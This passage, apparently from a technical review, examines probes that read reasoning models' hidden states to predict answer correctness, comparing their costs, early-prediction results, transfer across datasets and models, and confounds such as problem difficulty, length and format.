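or about 1.31 million. The first 512 after the product are the constants of the hidden units, the second 512 are the output weights, and the 1 is the output constant.

The probe in *ReProbe* uses the states from all layers for every token in a step. It compresses each token's input with a linear layer, passes the results through a small transformer (the type of network that language models use), averages them over the step and applies a two-layer classifier. It can therefore learn which tokens matter, whereas a plain average weights them all equally.

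The largest predictor is TrajSelector's, a language model with 600 million parameters called Qwen3-0.6B-Base. Yu and colleagues take the reasoning model's last-layer state at the end of each step, convert it to the small model's vector size, and feed in the sequence of vectors instead of text. The small model can therefore use earlier steps when scoring each step.

They copy the final label to every step, and they reduce the effect of wrong labels by giving the model three output classes: right, wrong and a "buffer". The loss for a step is

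−log(p_right + p_buffer) if the final answer is correct

−log(p_wrong + p_buffer) if it is incorrect

A sound step in a failed trace can go into the buffer without penalty. In the reported experiments, this loss beat an ordinary two-class loss. However, a model that put every step in the buffer would have zero loss and learn nothing. This evidently did not happen in training. The step score is p_right alone, which is not a probability of success in the usual sense. A step with p_right = 0.3 and p_buffer = 0.7 has zero loss when the final answer is correct, so the loss does not push its score higher.

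### Do larger predictors work better?

Three comparisons favour models more complex than a linear probe, though each has a caveat. In one, Piotrowski and colleagues found that boosted trees consistently beat logistic regression and two small neural networks on GSM8K, but they tuned the networks only lightly.

Ni and colleagues found that their transformer beat a linear probe, but the probe had to predict a label for every token, while the transformer predicted one for each step. The transformer also did worse when trained on token labels than on step labels, so part of the linear probe's disadvantage may come from the token-level labels.

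Xu and colleagues predicted success from the question alone, before the model wrote anything. Their two-layer probe beat a linear one in all eight combinations of model and benchmark, with an average AUROC of 0.67 against 0.60. But the two probes were trained with different methods, and the two-layer probe's figure uses whichever number of inputs gave the best result.

The evidence suggests that nonlinear probes can pick up some signal that linear probes miss, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the probes' larger size. A linear probe remains a sensible baseline for any larger design.

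### Where "lightweight" stops being true

Parameter counts are a poor guide to how much compute a predictor uses, because some predictors run once per step and others once per token. The estimates below are for a trace of 10,000 tokens in 200 steps. They count one multiplication per parameter each time the predictor runs, and leave out the extra work of attention. The first two rows assume 2,560 numbers per state.

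| Predictor | Parameters | Input | Operations per trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2,561 | One state per step | 500,000 |
| Two-layer network | 1.31 million | One state per step | 260 million |
| LiLaVe's trees | Up to about 31,000 tests | 80 states per answer | 24,000 tests |
| ReProbe's transformer | Under 10 million | Every token | Under 100 billion |
| TrajSelector's language model | 600 million | One state per step | 120 billion |
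| Process reward model | 7 billion | Every token | 70 trillion |

TrajSelector has at least 60 times as many parameters as ReProbe but does a similar amount of arithmetic, because it processes one vector while ReProbe processes about 50. Both do several hundred times less arithmetic than the 7-billion-parameter reward model. TrajSelector's memory use is proportionally closer to the reward model's than to a probe's. At two bytes per parameter, it takes up 1.2 gigabytes, compared with 14 gigabytes for the reward model, 2.6 megabytes for the two-layer network and 5 kilobytes for the logistic probe.

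Measured speedups are smaller than these ratios. On 500 MATH problems, Ni and colleagues found their probe 2.6 to 25 times as fast as the process reward models, including the time to extract its inputs. Piotrowski and colleagues warn that extracting hidden states can slow generation considerably. The volume of data is one likely reason. Qwen3-8B produces 4,096 numbers per token at each of its 36 layers, so saving every state from a 10,000-token trace at two bytes per number takes about 2.9 gigabytes. Saving only one layer's state at the end of each of 200 steps takes about 1.6 megabytes.

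Most of the saving in computation is lost if the software that generates the text cannot return hidden states, because the researcher then has to run the finished text through the model again, as Xu and colleagues do to collect states for their probes. For an 8-billion-parameter model and 10,000 tokens, this second pass takes about 80 trillion multiplications, slightly more than the reward model needs. That is acceptable for research, but it defeats the purpose of a score meant to save computation. Ni and colleagues avoid the second pass in training by building the extraction of hidden states into vLLM, a widely used program for running language models.

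Training also takes time and compute, and it must be repeated for every new generating model. Training one LiLaVe classifier takes three minutes on CPUs. Training ReProbe's probe takes four hours on one GPU. It also requires labels, whose total cost Ni and colleagues put at $200 in one passage and more than $2,000 in another. Yu and colleagues trained on about 134,000 long traces with eight H100 GPUs.

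Designs that need little compute can be nearly as accurate as large reward models. LiLaVe, trained on about 5,000 answers per benchmark, had an average AUROC of 0.86 across five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 0.87 for the better of two 8-billion-parameter reward models trained on more than 250,000 examples. LiLaVe had an advantage, however, because its training data had the same kinds of problems as the test and answers from the same model.

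### Value neurons

Most probes read the whole hidden state. Xu and colleagues tested how much of it a probe needs. They trained a two-layer network with 1,024 hidden units, summed the absolute weights attached to each entry in the hidden state, and removed the entries with the smallest totals. The AUROC barely changed even when they removed 99% of the entries. They call the remaining entries *value neurons*, by analogy with brain cells that respond to expected reward.

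In the main tests, the probe used the hidden state at the end of the question and had a moderate AUROC. With the state at the end of the response, its AUROC was mostly above 0.8 for four models on a set of mathematics problems.

The pruning result shows that a small set of entries is enough for the probe, but the other entries may also carry the signal. If the information is spread redundantly across the vector, many different small sets could work equally well. To establish that the signal is concentrated, a researcher would also have to show that a probe trained on the remaining 99% of entries does worse.

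The selected entries are at least partly stable. Xu and colleagues compared the top 1% of entries in Qwen-2.5-7B with the top 1% in a version of it trained with reinforcement learning. About 44% of the entries in one set also appeared in the other. The overlap (shared entries divided by all entries in either set) was 0.28, compared with 0.005 for random sets.

They then set the value neurons to zero while a 7-billion-parameter model worked on problems from MATH500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. Each test zeroed 1% of the entries in one layer, or about 36. As controls, they zeroed random entries and entries chosen by Wanda, a method that ranks parts of a network by the size of their weights and activations. The unmodified model solved 75.2% of the problems.

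| Layer | Value neurons zeroed | Random entries zeroed | Wanda's entries zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 73.4% |

Another control used the same kind of probe, trained to predict the next token instead of success. Zeroing its top 1% of entries did no harm, and accuracy averaged 76.4%. Zeroing the layer-2 value neurons cut accuracy from 93.0% to 52.8% on GSM8K, but changed it by less than four points on two tests of factual recall.

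The model clearly depends on these entries, but it is much less clear that this is because they represent the chance of success. Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and name two possible confounds. The selection may change with the rollouts used to train the probe, and the chosen entries may overlap with entries that have unusually large values. As a separate control, they zeroed the largest activations, which left accuracy at 76.0%, but they tested this only in layer 2, not in layer 5, where the collapse was worst.

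The contrast with factual recall may also be due to answer length. A mathematics solution runs to hundreds of tokens, so the effects of any general damage to the model have more time to accumulate than in a short recall answer.

Zero may also be a poor choice of replacement value. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for a model's activations. If an entry normally stays near 20, setting it to zero deletes information and also gives later layers an input they have never received. Replacing each entry with its average value would be a less disruptive test.

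Training a new probe on the altered hidden states would also help. *Refit the Probe* (2026) recommends this check for experiments that delete a direction from the hidden states, because a new probe can often still recover the information. The same reasoning applies to zeroing single entries. If a new probe still predicted success after the value neurons were zeroed, a loss of information about success could not explain the drop in accuracy.

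## How early a probe can predict success

A step score saves computation only if it predicts the outcome well before the trace ends. Researchers test how early this is possible by applying probes at different points in a trace, from the first token to a stated answer. The results depend heavily on whether the model has already written an answer.

### Scoring answers inside a trace

In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang and colleagues begin with the easiest case, in which the model has just stated an intermediate answer. They study six reasoning models. DeepSeek made five of them by fine-tuning Llama and Qwen models on traces from its larger model R1, and the Qwen team trained the sixth, QwQ-32B, with reinforcement learning. The problems come from GSM8K, MATH, AIME (a high-school mathematics competition) and KnowLogic (multiple-choice logic questions).

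The probe's input is the last layer's hidden state at the end of each chunk, a stretch of the trace that contains an intermediate answer and usually begins with a word such as "wait". The team tried linear probes and two-layer networks with 16 or 32 hidden units, and chose a linear probe in 15 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset. Their selection procedure favours linear probes because it picks the smallest of the ten most accurate probes.

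They report an AUROC above 0.7 whenever the training and test problems came from the same dataset, but their table lists 0.67 for the 8-billion-parameter model on KnowLogic. The 32-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model had an AUROC above 0.9 on AIME, though that test had only 25 problems and 104 chunks. Calibration error was below 0.1 in 18 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset. It was higher for four of the six models on AIME (0.10 to 0.14), for QwQ-32B on MATH (0.13) and for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on KnowLogic (0.10).

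A probe for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has no training in long reasoning, did much worse on MATH than one for the reasoning model built on Llama 3.1 8B. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on long traces strengthens the signal. But the probe for the Instruct model was trained on one example per problem and the probe for the reasoning model on about six, which may explain some of the gap.

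### Forecasting an answer or checking one

Zhang and colleagues then moved the probe back to the ends of earlier paragraphs and trained it to predict whether the next answer would be correct. For the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH, accuracy rose as the answer approached:

| Position in the chunk | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10% | 65% |
| 50% | 69% |
| 95% | 74% |
| At the answer | 79% |

Most of the improvement came in the first and last tenths of the chunk. Calibration error fell sooner, reaching its minimum of 0.03 about 60% of the way through.

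Accuracy is a poor measure here because 77% of the chunks in this model's training data for MATH contain a correct answer. On a similar mix, always guessing "correct" would be about as accurate as the probe at its best. The AUROC, which is 0.5 for a constant guess, also increased as the reasoning approached the answer.

If a probe gets a good score midway through a chunk, it may be forecasting an answer the model has yet to reach or checking one the model has already found. This affects how much computation the probe can save. If the model already has the answer, the probe can save only some rechecking, whereas a true forecast could also save the work of finding the answer.

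The look-ahead experiment mixes the two. Its test set has 3,380 chunks from 491 problems, so about 85% of the chunks follow an earlier answer in the same trace. Suppose a model has worked out that 17 × 24 is 408 and then writes "Wait, let me double-check." That sentence starts a new chunk, and a probe near the beginning of the chunk can do well just by judging the 408 the model has already written.

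*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) separates forecasting from checking more carefully. It uses a version of Ouro, a model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs its 48 layers four times for each token. An earlier version of the test used all the text before the final-answer line, but when Kirin audited 1,557 answers to synthetic logic questions, 56% had already stated the correct conclusion before that line.

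On GSM8K, Kirin tried to prevent this by also cutting the text wherever the reference number first appeared. That created another leak, because solutions that never mentioned the correct number were not cut early. The cutoff point therefore depended on the label the probe was supposed to predict.

The stricter test uses only the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and only traces in which the model has not stated an answer by then. On the logic questions, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's token probabilities. Question difficulty could explain much of this result but not all of it, because the probe also scored the correct attempt higher in 74% of 73 pairs of correct and incorrect attempts at the same question. This is good evidence that the probe predicts whether an attempt will succeed, though it comes from one small model and one type of problem. The same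 comparison on GSM8K was inconclusive.

### From the first token onwards

In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025) trained probes at 10% intervals through each solution, starting before the model had written anything. They used Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on three sets of mathematics problems: AQuA (multiple-choice algebra), Cn-k12 (Chinese school exercises) and Olympiad (competition problems). Each probe was a small network with three hidden layers, trained on 10,000 solutions and tested on 1,000. Half of the solutions were correct, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

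| Model and problems | Before the first token | 10% | 50% | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, AQuA | 60.0% | 51.5% | 60.1% | 69.4% |
| Llama, Cn-k12 | 69.1% | 67.7% | 67.2% | 70.9% |
| Llama, Olympiad | 76.4% | 75.1% | 76.5% | 75.9% |
| Mistral, AQuA | 64.7% | 54.4% | 65.1% | 80.2% |
| Mistral, Cn-k12 | 67.1% | 68.0% | 67.8% | 71.4% |
| Mistral, Olympiad | 71.8% | 71.7% | 74.2% | 75.9% |

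With 1,000 test solutions, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points. On AQuA, the probe is clearly more accurate when it has the whole solution. For Llama on the Olympiad problems, it is not measurably more accurate with the solution than with the question alone. The accuracies in the first column are probably somewhat too high, because Afzal and colleagues compared the layers on the test set and kept the best one.

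A live system cannot use the intermediate columns directly, because a solution's final length, and therefore its 10% mark, is unknown during generation. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025) instead probes the hidden state after a fixed number of tokens. With Qwen3-8B on MATH, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.84 after just four tokens of reasoning. Four tokens contain hardly any reasoning, so the probe is in effect predicting from the question. David chose 750 easy problems, of which the model solved 85%, and 750 hard ones, of which it solved 32%. AUROC was 0.77 within the easy group and 0.72 within the hard group, so part of the 0.84 comes from telling the two groups apart.

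The labels in this experiment may also be unreliable. David stopped every solution at 512 tokens, and 566 of the 1,500 reached that limit, so some solutions labeled as failures may just be unfinished. Kirin reports that 61% of Ouro's GSM8K answers counted as correct with a limit of 224 tokens, while with a limit of 448, 94% of the answers that the software could read were correct. Under a tight limit, a probe may learn to predict length instead of correctness.

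Testing a probe at fixed token positions also introduces a selection effect. Only long traces have a 512th token, and hard problems tend to produce long traces, so each later position tests the probe on a harder and less varied set. David found that AUROC fell at later positions and attributes this to the changing sample. To measure how much further reasoning improves the probe's predictions, researchers should compare early and late scores on the same traces.

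Results from other studies differ on how quickly the signal grows. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (Sun, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on GSM8K. Probes on the first two steps had an average AUROC of 0.63 across layers, while probes that used the end of the solution averaged 0.83 and peaked at 0.87. In *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026), a different hidden-state score also improved as it covered more of the trace, and the first 75% was usually nearly as good as the whole. By contrast, *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.787 after the first step and 0.800 for the full trace, but from only 89 examples.

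The mix of problems probably explains some of the disagreement. David's test combines very easy and very hard problems, which a probe can tell apart immediately. GSM8K problems are more alike, so success depends more on what happens during the solution. Sun and colleagues' late probe also reads the state just before the marker that introduces the final answer. The last step has usually worked out the number by then, so the probe is mostly checking an answer that already exists.

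### Is the answer already there?

If a probe can predict success early, the model may have computed the answer before writing out the reasoning. The hidden state could also reflect something less specific, such as a familiar type of problem or a sensible plan.

*Exploring belief states in LLM chains of thought* uses a linear probe to predict the correct answer from Gemma-3 27B's hidden states on 500 difficult exam questions with two options each. Solutions averaged 260 tokens, and the experiment covered the last 100. The probe's accuracy stayed near chance until the last 40 tokens and approached the model's own only in the last ten. With 500 questions and about 5,000 numbers per hidden state, the probe could easily have missed a weak signal. Still, the result suggests that this model does not settle on an answer early in a form that a linear probe can read.

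Afzal and colleagues interrupted Llama with an instruction to stop and give the answer if it already knew it. Halfway through 100 Olympiad solutions, the reply matched the eventual answer in only 28 cases, although the probe could predict success on these problems with 76% accuracy from the start. The instruction worked badly, since only 57 replies matched even at 99% of the solution. On Cn-k12, where more replies matched, Llama was right 33% of the time when interrupted halfway and 24% of the time when it answered without any reasoning, so it had done some of the work by the halfway point, but not all of it.

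Activation patching is a more direct test of what a hidden state contains. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, 2026) copied states from written solutions to GSM8K problems into a second run of the same model, with the same question but an instruction to give only the answer. Without a patch, Llama 3.1 8B solved 8.7% of the problems under that instruction, compared with 84.6% when it wrote out its reasoning.

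For 99.5% of the problems, at least one patch produced the correct answer. But each problem gets a patch for every token at about half of the layers, often thousands in all, so the average success rate is more informative. That rate was 34% for states from the first quarter of the solution and 22% for states from the last quarter. In a control, random vectors of the same length replaced the states behind successful patches, and only 21% of those patches still worked.

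Early states helped mainly by getting the model to reason. Patches that led it to write out a full solution succeeded 62.5% of the time, while those that led to a bare answer succeeded 10.8% of the time. When the model could write fewer than 25 tokens after the patch, states from the last quarter did best. So an early state can help the model reach the answer without containing it, while late states are more likely to contain it.

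In November 2026, Mehrafarin and Konstas extended the method to 25 tasks in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They labeled a state "recovering" if patching it into the direct run gave the correct answer, and "failed" otherwise. On average, 17% of Llama's states and 28% of Qwen 2.5 7B's were recovering. A linear probe distinguished recovering states from failed ones with an average AUROC of 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen.

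Since early states recover the answer more often, a probe could do fairly well just by detecting a token's position. Shuffling the labels among states at the same position and retraining the probe lowered AUROC to 0.55 and 0.53, so position explains little of the result.

A state is labeled as recovering if it helps a different run, so it may not be promising in the sense of a step score. Recovering states also occur in solutions that end in the wrong answer, though they are more common in correct ones. In the GSM8K study, a randomly chosen correct solution had a higher share of successful patches than a randomly chosen incorrect one 82% of the time.

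Mehrafarin and Konstas also built a direction for each question by averaging its recovering states and subtracting half the average of its failed ones. Turning the direct run's last state to point in this direction raised Llama's average accuracy from 46% to 85%, compared with 69% with written reasoning. This shows that a suitable direction exists for most questions, but building it requires the correct answer. On a true-or-false question, the recovering states are by definition those that push the model towards the right option, so their average may encode little more than that option. Using one direction for a whole task did not help, and neither did training a model to predict the direction from the prompt.

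### Transfer to other problems

A probe is much more useful if it works on problems unlike its training data. Zhang and colleagues tested each probe on the other datasets. The table gives AUROC for the 8-billion-parameter model, with calibration error in brackets.

| Trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 (0.05) | 0.80 (0.08) | 0.69 (0.25) | 0.56 (0.10) |
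| MATH | 0.83 (0.04) | 0.84 (0.03) | 0.76 (0.28) | 0.63 (0.08) |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 (0.17) | 0.74 (0.19) | 0.81 (0.31) | 0.67 (0.07) |

Probes trained on GSM8K or MATH lose little accuracy when tested on the other dataset. On AIME, the MATH probe still ranks answers fairly well, but its scores are no longer reliable as probabilities. A change in the base rate could be enough to make them unreliable. About 77% of the MATH training chunks are correct, compared with only about 12% of the AIME test chunks, a figure implied by the accuracy, precision and recall that Zhang and colleagues report.

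If nothing else differs between the datasets, Bayes' rule gives the correction:

new odds = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] ÷ [π / (1 − π)]

where π is the old proportion of correct answers and π′ the new one. A score of 0.8 corresponds to odds of 4. With π = 0.77 and π′ = 0.12, the new odds are about 0.16, which is a probability of 0.14. A rule that stops at 0.8 would therefore accept many wrong answers on AIME. The correction leaves the ranking unchanged, and a researcher needs only enough labelled examples to estimate π′.

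When probes trained on mathematics are tested on logic, the ranking itself gets worse, with an AUROC of 0.56 or 0.63. However, even the probe trained on logic reached only 0.67, so most of the MATH probe's weakness does not come from the transfer. Results for the other models are inconsistent. With QwQ-32B, the MATH probe reached 0.76 on KnowLogic but only 0.55 on GSM8K, which should have been the easier transfer. The tables for the other five models all repeat the same AUROCs for probes tested on their own dataset, apparently by mistake, so they don't show how much each probe lost in the transfer.

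Changing the format of solutions can reduce a probe's performance as much as changing the subject. Sun and colleagues trained a probe on GSM8K solutions with numbered steps, where its AUROC was 0.87. The AUROC fell to 0.73 on MATH problems, 0.64 on MMLU (a set of exam questions in many subjects), and 0.60 on GSM8K solutions without the numbered format. Probes that identify the number of the current step transferred much better, with accuracies of at least 0.83 in all these settings. A model apparently represents its place in a solution more consistently than its chance of success.

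The probes for recovering states show a similar pattern. On a new task, their average AUROC was 0.66 for Llama and 0.63 for Qwen, and it was higher between tasks of the same type. Llama probes trained on arithmetic reached only 0.55 to 0.60 on other types. Probes for the final answer can transfer too. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), probes trained on MMLU identified the answer to difficult science questions with an accuracy of 68% for DeepSeek-R1 and 51% for GPT-OSS, where guessing among the four options would give 25%. (Ni and colleagues also apply their mathematics-trained probe to planning and question answering.)

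### Transfer to updated models

Developers often continue to train a model after its release, which can change its hidden states. The most relevant evidence comes from Kirin, who trained probes on one version of Ouro to rank finished answers by quality. These probes worked on sibling versions without retraining.

Studies of probes for other properties give mixed results. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) finds that probes for harmful prompts still work after developers fine-tune a model on a stronger model's reasoning. The study excludes models trained only by reinforcement learning because the available ones barely differed from their original models.

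Reinforcement learning can hurt a probe's performance more than that suggests. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tests a probe that reads information given in the prompt while the model trains on coding tasks. Without retraining, the probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714. A probe retrained on each new version of the model fell only to 0.792, so retraining recovered about half of the loss. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) reports that retraining safety probes after fine-tuning recovered most of their loss.

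Token position may also matter. *Represented but misread* (2026) examines probes that detect the authorship of a text. After the model was trained further, the original probes still worked on the tokens of the text itself, but less well where the model forms its answer. Many correctness probes read states at or near that point, so anyone who updates a model should retest its probe on freshly labelled traces before relying on the scores.

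## Difficulty, length and wording as rival explanations

A probe can predict failure by detecting that a problem is hard, without measuring the quality of the reasoning. Suppose a model solves half the problems in a test 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. A score based only on which half a problem belongs to would be 0.9 for every attempt at an easy problem and 0.1 for every attempt at a hard one.

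Nine out of ten correct attempts are at easy problems, and nine out of ten incorrect attempts are at hard ones. If we draw one of each at random, the correct attempt has the higher score 81% of the time. In another 18% of cases both attempts come from the same half and the scores tie, which counts as half a success. So

AUROC = 0.81 + 0.18 / 2 = 0.90

The score is also perfectly calibrated, since attempts with a score of 0.9 succeed 90% of the time. But every attempt at a given problem gets the same score, so the AUROC within a problem is 0.5, and using the score to choose among 64 attempts is no better than picking one at random.

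Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) use a similar example in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* to argue for a *within-question* measure. It pairs a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question, and gives the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. They compared four ways of getting a confidence score from a model without a probe. Asking the model for a yes-or-no verdict gave the best calibration, with an error of 0.005, but ranked only 52% of the pairs correctly. Using the probability of a "correct" verdict gave a calibration error of 0.030, but ranked 62% correctly and was the most useful of the four for choosing among answers.

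### How much the question gives away

Whether a model will answer a question correctly is partly predictable before it writes anything. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on hidden states at the end of the prompt and compared them with predictors based on the question's length and on TF-IDF, which represents a text by how often it uses distinctive words. The table gives average AUROC over three sets of mathematics problems. The Qwen models answered each question once, while GPT-OSS-20B answered five times and was scored on the majority answer.

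| Model | Success rate | Probe | TF-IDF | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 72% | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 81% | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 53% | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | 87% | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium | 91% | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high | 92% | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

The probe usually beats both baselines, although question length does better for the general-purpose Qwen model. For GPT-OSS-20B, the prediction gets worse as the model reasons for longer. This could be because more of the outcome then depends on what happens during the reasoning. But a two-layer network still reached 0.76 at the high setting, so some of the information may still be present and just harder for a linear probe to extract.

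Probes could also predict how hard people found competition problems, as measured by ratings based on students' results. The rank correlation was 0.83 to 0.87, compared with 0.40 to 0.64 when probes predicted the model's own success rate. Part of this gap may come from noisier labels, since Lugoloobi and colleagues estimated GPT-OSS-20B's success rate from only five attempts per problem. Still, hidden states clearly contain a strong signal of difficulty that a correctness probe could pick up.

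For some purposes, a probe should measure problem difficulty. Lugoloobi and colleagues used their probes to send each MATH problem to one of five model configurations, and matched the accuracy of the most expensive one at about 70% lower cost. This choice depends on differences between problems, so it requires no information about a particular attempt.

### Does an early probe read more than difficulty?

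Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, splits the usual AUROC into two parts:

AUROC = λ × AUROC_within + (1 − λ) × AUROC_between

Here λ is the share of correct-incorrect pairs in which both attempts are at the same problem. If our example has 100 problems, λ is less than 0.4%. Ranking all of those same-problem pairs correctly, instead of at chance, would raise the overall AUROC by less than 0.002. If a study samples only one attempt per problem, as David did, λ is zero and the AUROC includes no comparison between attempts at the same problem.

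To test how well difficulty alone predicts whether a solution is correct, Bulut scored each of 192,315 solutions by DeepSeek-R1 by the success rate of the other attempts at the same problem. Most problems (92%) had only one other attempt. This score uses neither the question nor the solution, but its AUROC was 0.873, higher than many of the probe results in earlier sections. On a set of difficult science questions with 256 attempts each, the same method reached 0.917.

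Bulut then rebuilt David's experiment, in which a probe reached an AUROC of 0.84 after four tokens of reasoning. He used a public collection of solutions by a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, with 256 solutions to each of 128 MATH problems. Across problems, the probe's AUROC was 0.849. Within the 22 problems that had enough successes and failures, it was 0.496, with a 95% interval of 0.466 to 0.527, and the probe did no better than chance within problems at any of ten positions up to the 512th token.

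The AUROC across problems also fell to 0.586 by the 16th token, even though the set of solutions stayed the same. David attributed a similar decline to a changing sample, but Bulut's result suggests that a decline could also occur because information about the problem fades from the latest token's state as the model writes.

Training a probe across problems does little to make it learn differences between attempts at the same problem, so its failure does not prove that those differences are absent. Bulut therefore subtracted each problem's average hidden state and trained a new probe on what remained. The new probe was still at chance after four tokens but reached 0.556 after 32. Probes trained separately for each problem found a strong signal in three of the 22, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.92 after four tokens. In two of those three, failed attempts were four to six times shorter than successful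 ones, because the model sometimes answered without reasoning. The hidden states therefore contain some early information about the attempt, but little on average.

A separate test on two small models used question features, such as official difficulty level and topic, as its baseline. Adding 15 summaries of the model's first 512 tokens raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.85. With only 17 test problems, the interval for the gain ran from −0.05 to 0.17, so a moderate benefit remains possible.

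*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* includes a small within-problem test that is more favourable to probes, but it uses complete traces. For four models, incorrect traces received higher error scores than correct traces for the same problem. The average gap ranged from 0.13 to 0.69 standard deviations, with 13 to 24 usable problems per model. The test found no reliable difference for a fifth model, which was trained for long reasoning.

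A probe can learn what hard questions look like in general, so difficulty can still explain its score even when no question appears in both the training and test data. *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* (2026) splits its data this way and reports AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.88 after a fifth of the response. The dataset has 86 questions with three answers each, and for most questions the answers are all correct or all incorrect. Too few questions have both kinds of answer to show whether the score can distinguish correct from incorrect attempts at the same question.

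### Length, position and format

Even two attempts at the same problem can differ in length, and failed traces tend to be longer. A probe could use this difference to predict failure if hidden states encode how far the model has got. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard, 2026) trained linear probes to predict which tenth of a trace a token came from, using three models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and about 25,000 mathematics problems. The best probe for each model was right 30% to 36% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

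On traces longer than 16,000 tokens, which the training data excluded, the probes' accuracy fell to between 13% and 25%. A probe that detected progress towards a solution should have been more accurate on these traces. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues caution that their probes may partly reflect the token's position and the expected length of the trace. Tokens can be counted without a probe, so a correctness probe should at least beat a prediction based on length.

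Format can mislead a probe in the same way. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes to distinguish three kinds of reasoning in Qwen3-14B. Accuracy was 100%, but it fell to chance once they removed the effects of the source dataset, the number of answer options and the response length. However, each kind of reasoning came from a single dataset, so removing the dataset's effect also removed differences due to the kind of reasoning. The 100% accuracy is therefore not evidence of distinct reasoning modes, though such modes may still exist.

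Correctness labels can also correlate with a question's wording. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a test that combines easy older questions with questions about events after the model's training data ends. A probe can do well on this test by detecting mentions of 2025. The remedy is to add obscure older questions that the model also gets wrong and to compare the probe with a classifier that uses only features of the prompt.

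Another check is to compare the probe with a classifier that uses the reasoning text itself. Subhnil and colleagues found that a classifier with eleven text features scored 0.77 to 0.78, compared with 0.81 for their probe. *Hidden Error Awareness* found a much wider gap at the first step, with 0.59 for the text classifier and 0.79 for the probe.

### Kirin's looped-model study

Kirin's study (November 2026 version) applies most of these checks to the same probe. The model is again Ouro, which loops through its layers four times per token. Each logic question gives some facts and rules and asks whether a statement is true, false or unknown. Kirin sampled four answers to each question and averaged the hidden states over the prompt and the first 48 tokens of the answer. Kirin chose 48 tokens, without using the correctness of the answers, because it was the longest tested limit at which at least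 three quarters of the training answers had not yet stated a conclusion.

The probe's AUROC was 0.758, from 599 questions. Token confidence is a weak baseline, at 0.515. The length of the prompt and the number of rules needed for the proof reached 0.686 on their own.

Kirin made that comparison after seeing the main result, so a new experiment used 1,164 harder questions and an analysis fixed in advance. Its baseline added six question features, including prompt length and proof depth.

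| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Token confidence | 0.530 |
| Token confidence and question features | 0.681 |
| Hidden states | 0.683 |
| All three | 0.734 |

The hidden states predicted about as well as the baseline, and adding them to the baseline raised the AUROC by 0.053, with an interval from −0.006 to 0.109. The interval changed with how the software divided the questions for cross-validation, and it excluded zero in 16 of 31 random orderings.

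The baseline was unusually strict because one of its six features was the correct option, which is unknown for a new question. Kirin included it because the hidden states also contain information about it. On 155 wrong answers from the first experiment, a probe trained to predict the model's answer predicted the correct option 70% of the time and the model's eventual answer only 17% of the time.

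Comparing correct and incorrect answers to the same question gave clearer evidence that the probe measures more than difficulty. In the 1,164-question experiment, the probe scored the correct answer higher in 74% of 73 test pairs (interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for the baseline. Across all 237 available pairs, with each answer scored by a probe that had not trained on its question, the correct answer scored higher in 71%. The same analysis of the 599 questions gave 68% of 209 pairs.

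The probe may be detecting how early an answer states its conclusion. In 78% of the 237 pairs, the incorrect answer stated its conclusion earlier than the correct one. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly, but only 52% of the others. Kirin ran this check after seeing the results, and the second figure comes from only 52 pairs. Still, the pattern fits Bulut's finding that some early signals come from attempts that skip the reasoning.

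The same information is largely available in the text. Kirin fine-tuned DeBERTa, a language model, on the prompt and the same 48 tokens. It ranked 72% of the 73 pairs correctly, and a simple TF-IDF classifier ranked 75%. Across the 1,164 questions, DeBERTa's AUROC was 0.701, slightly above the probe's. DeBERTa was less consistent on the 599 questions, where its AUROC fell from 0.770 to 0.523 when Kirin based the labels on the first final answer in each response instead of the last, while the probe reached 0.777. The probe may therefore be more convenient, but these results don't establish that the hidden states contain a warning that is missing from the text.

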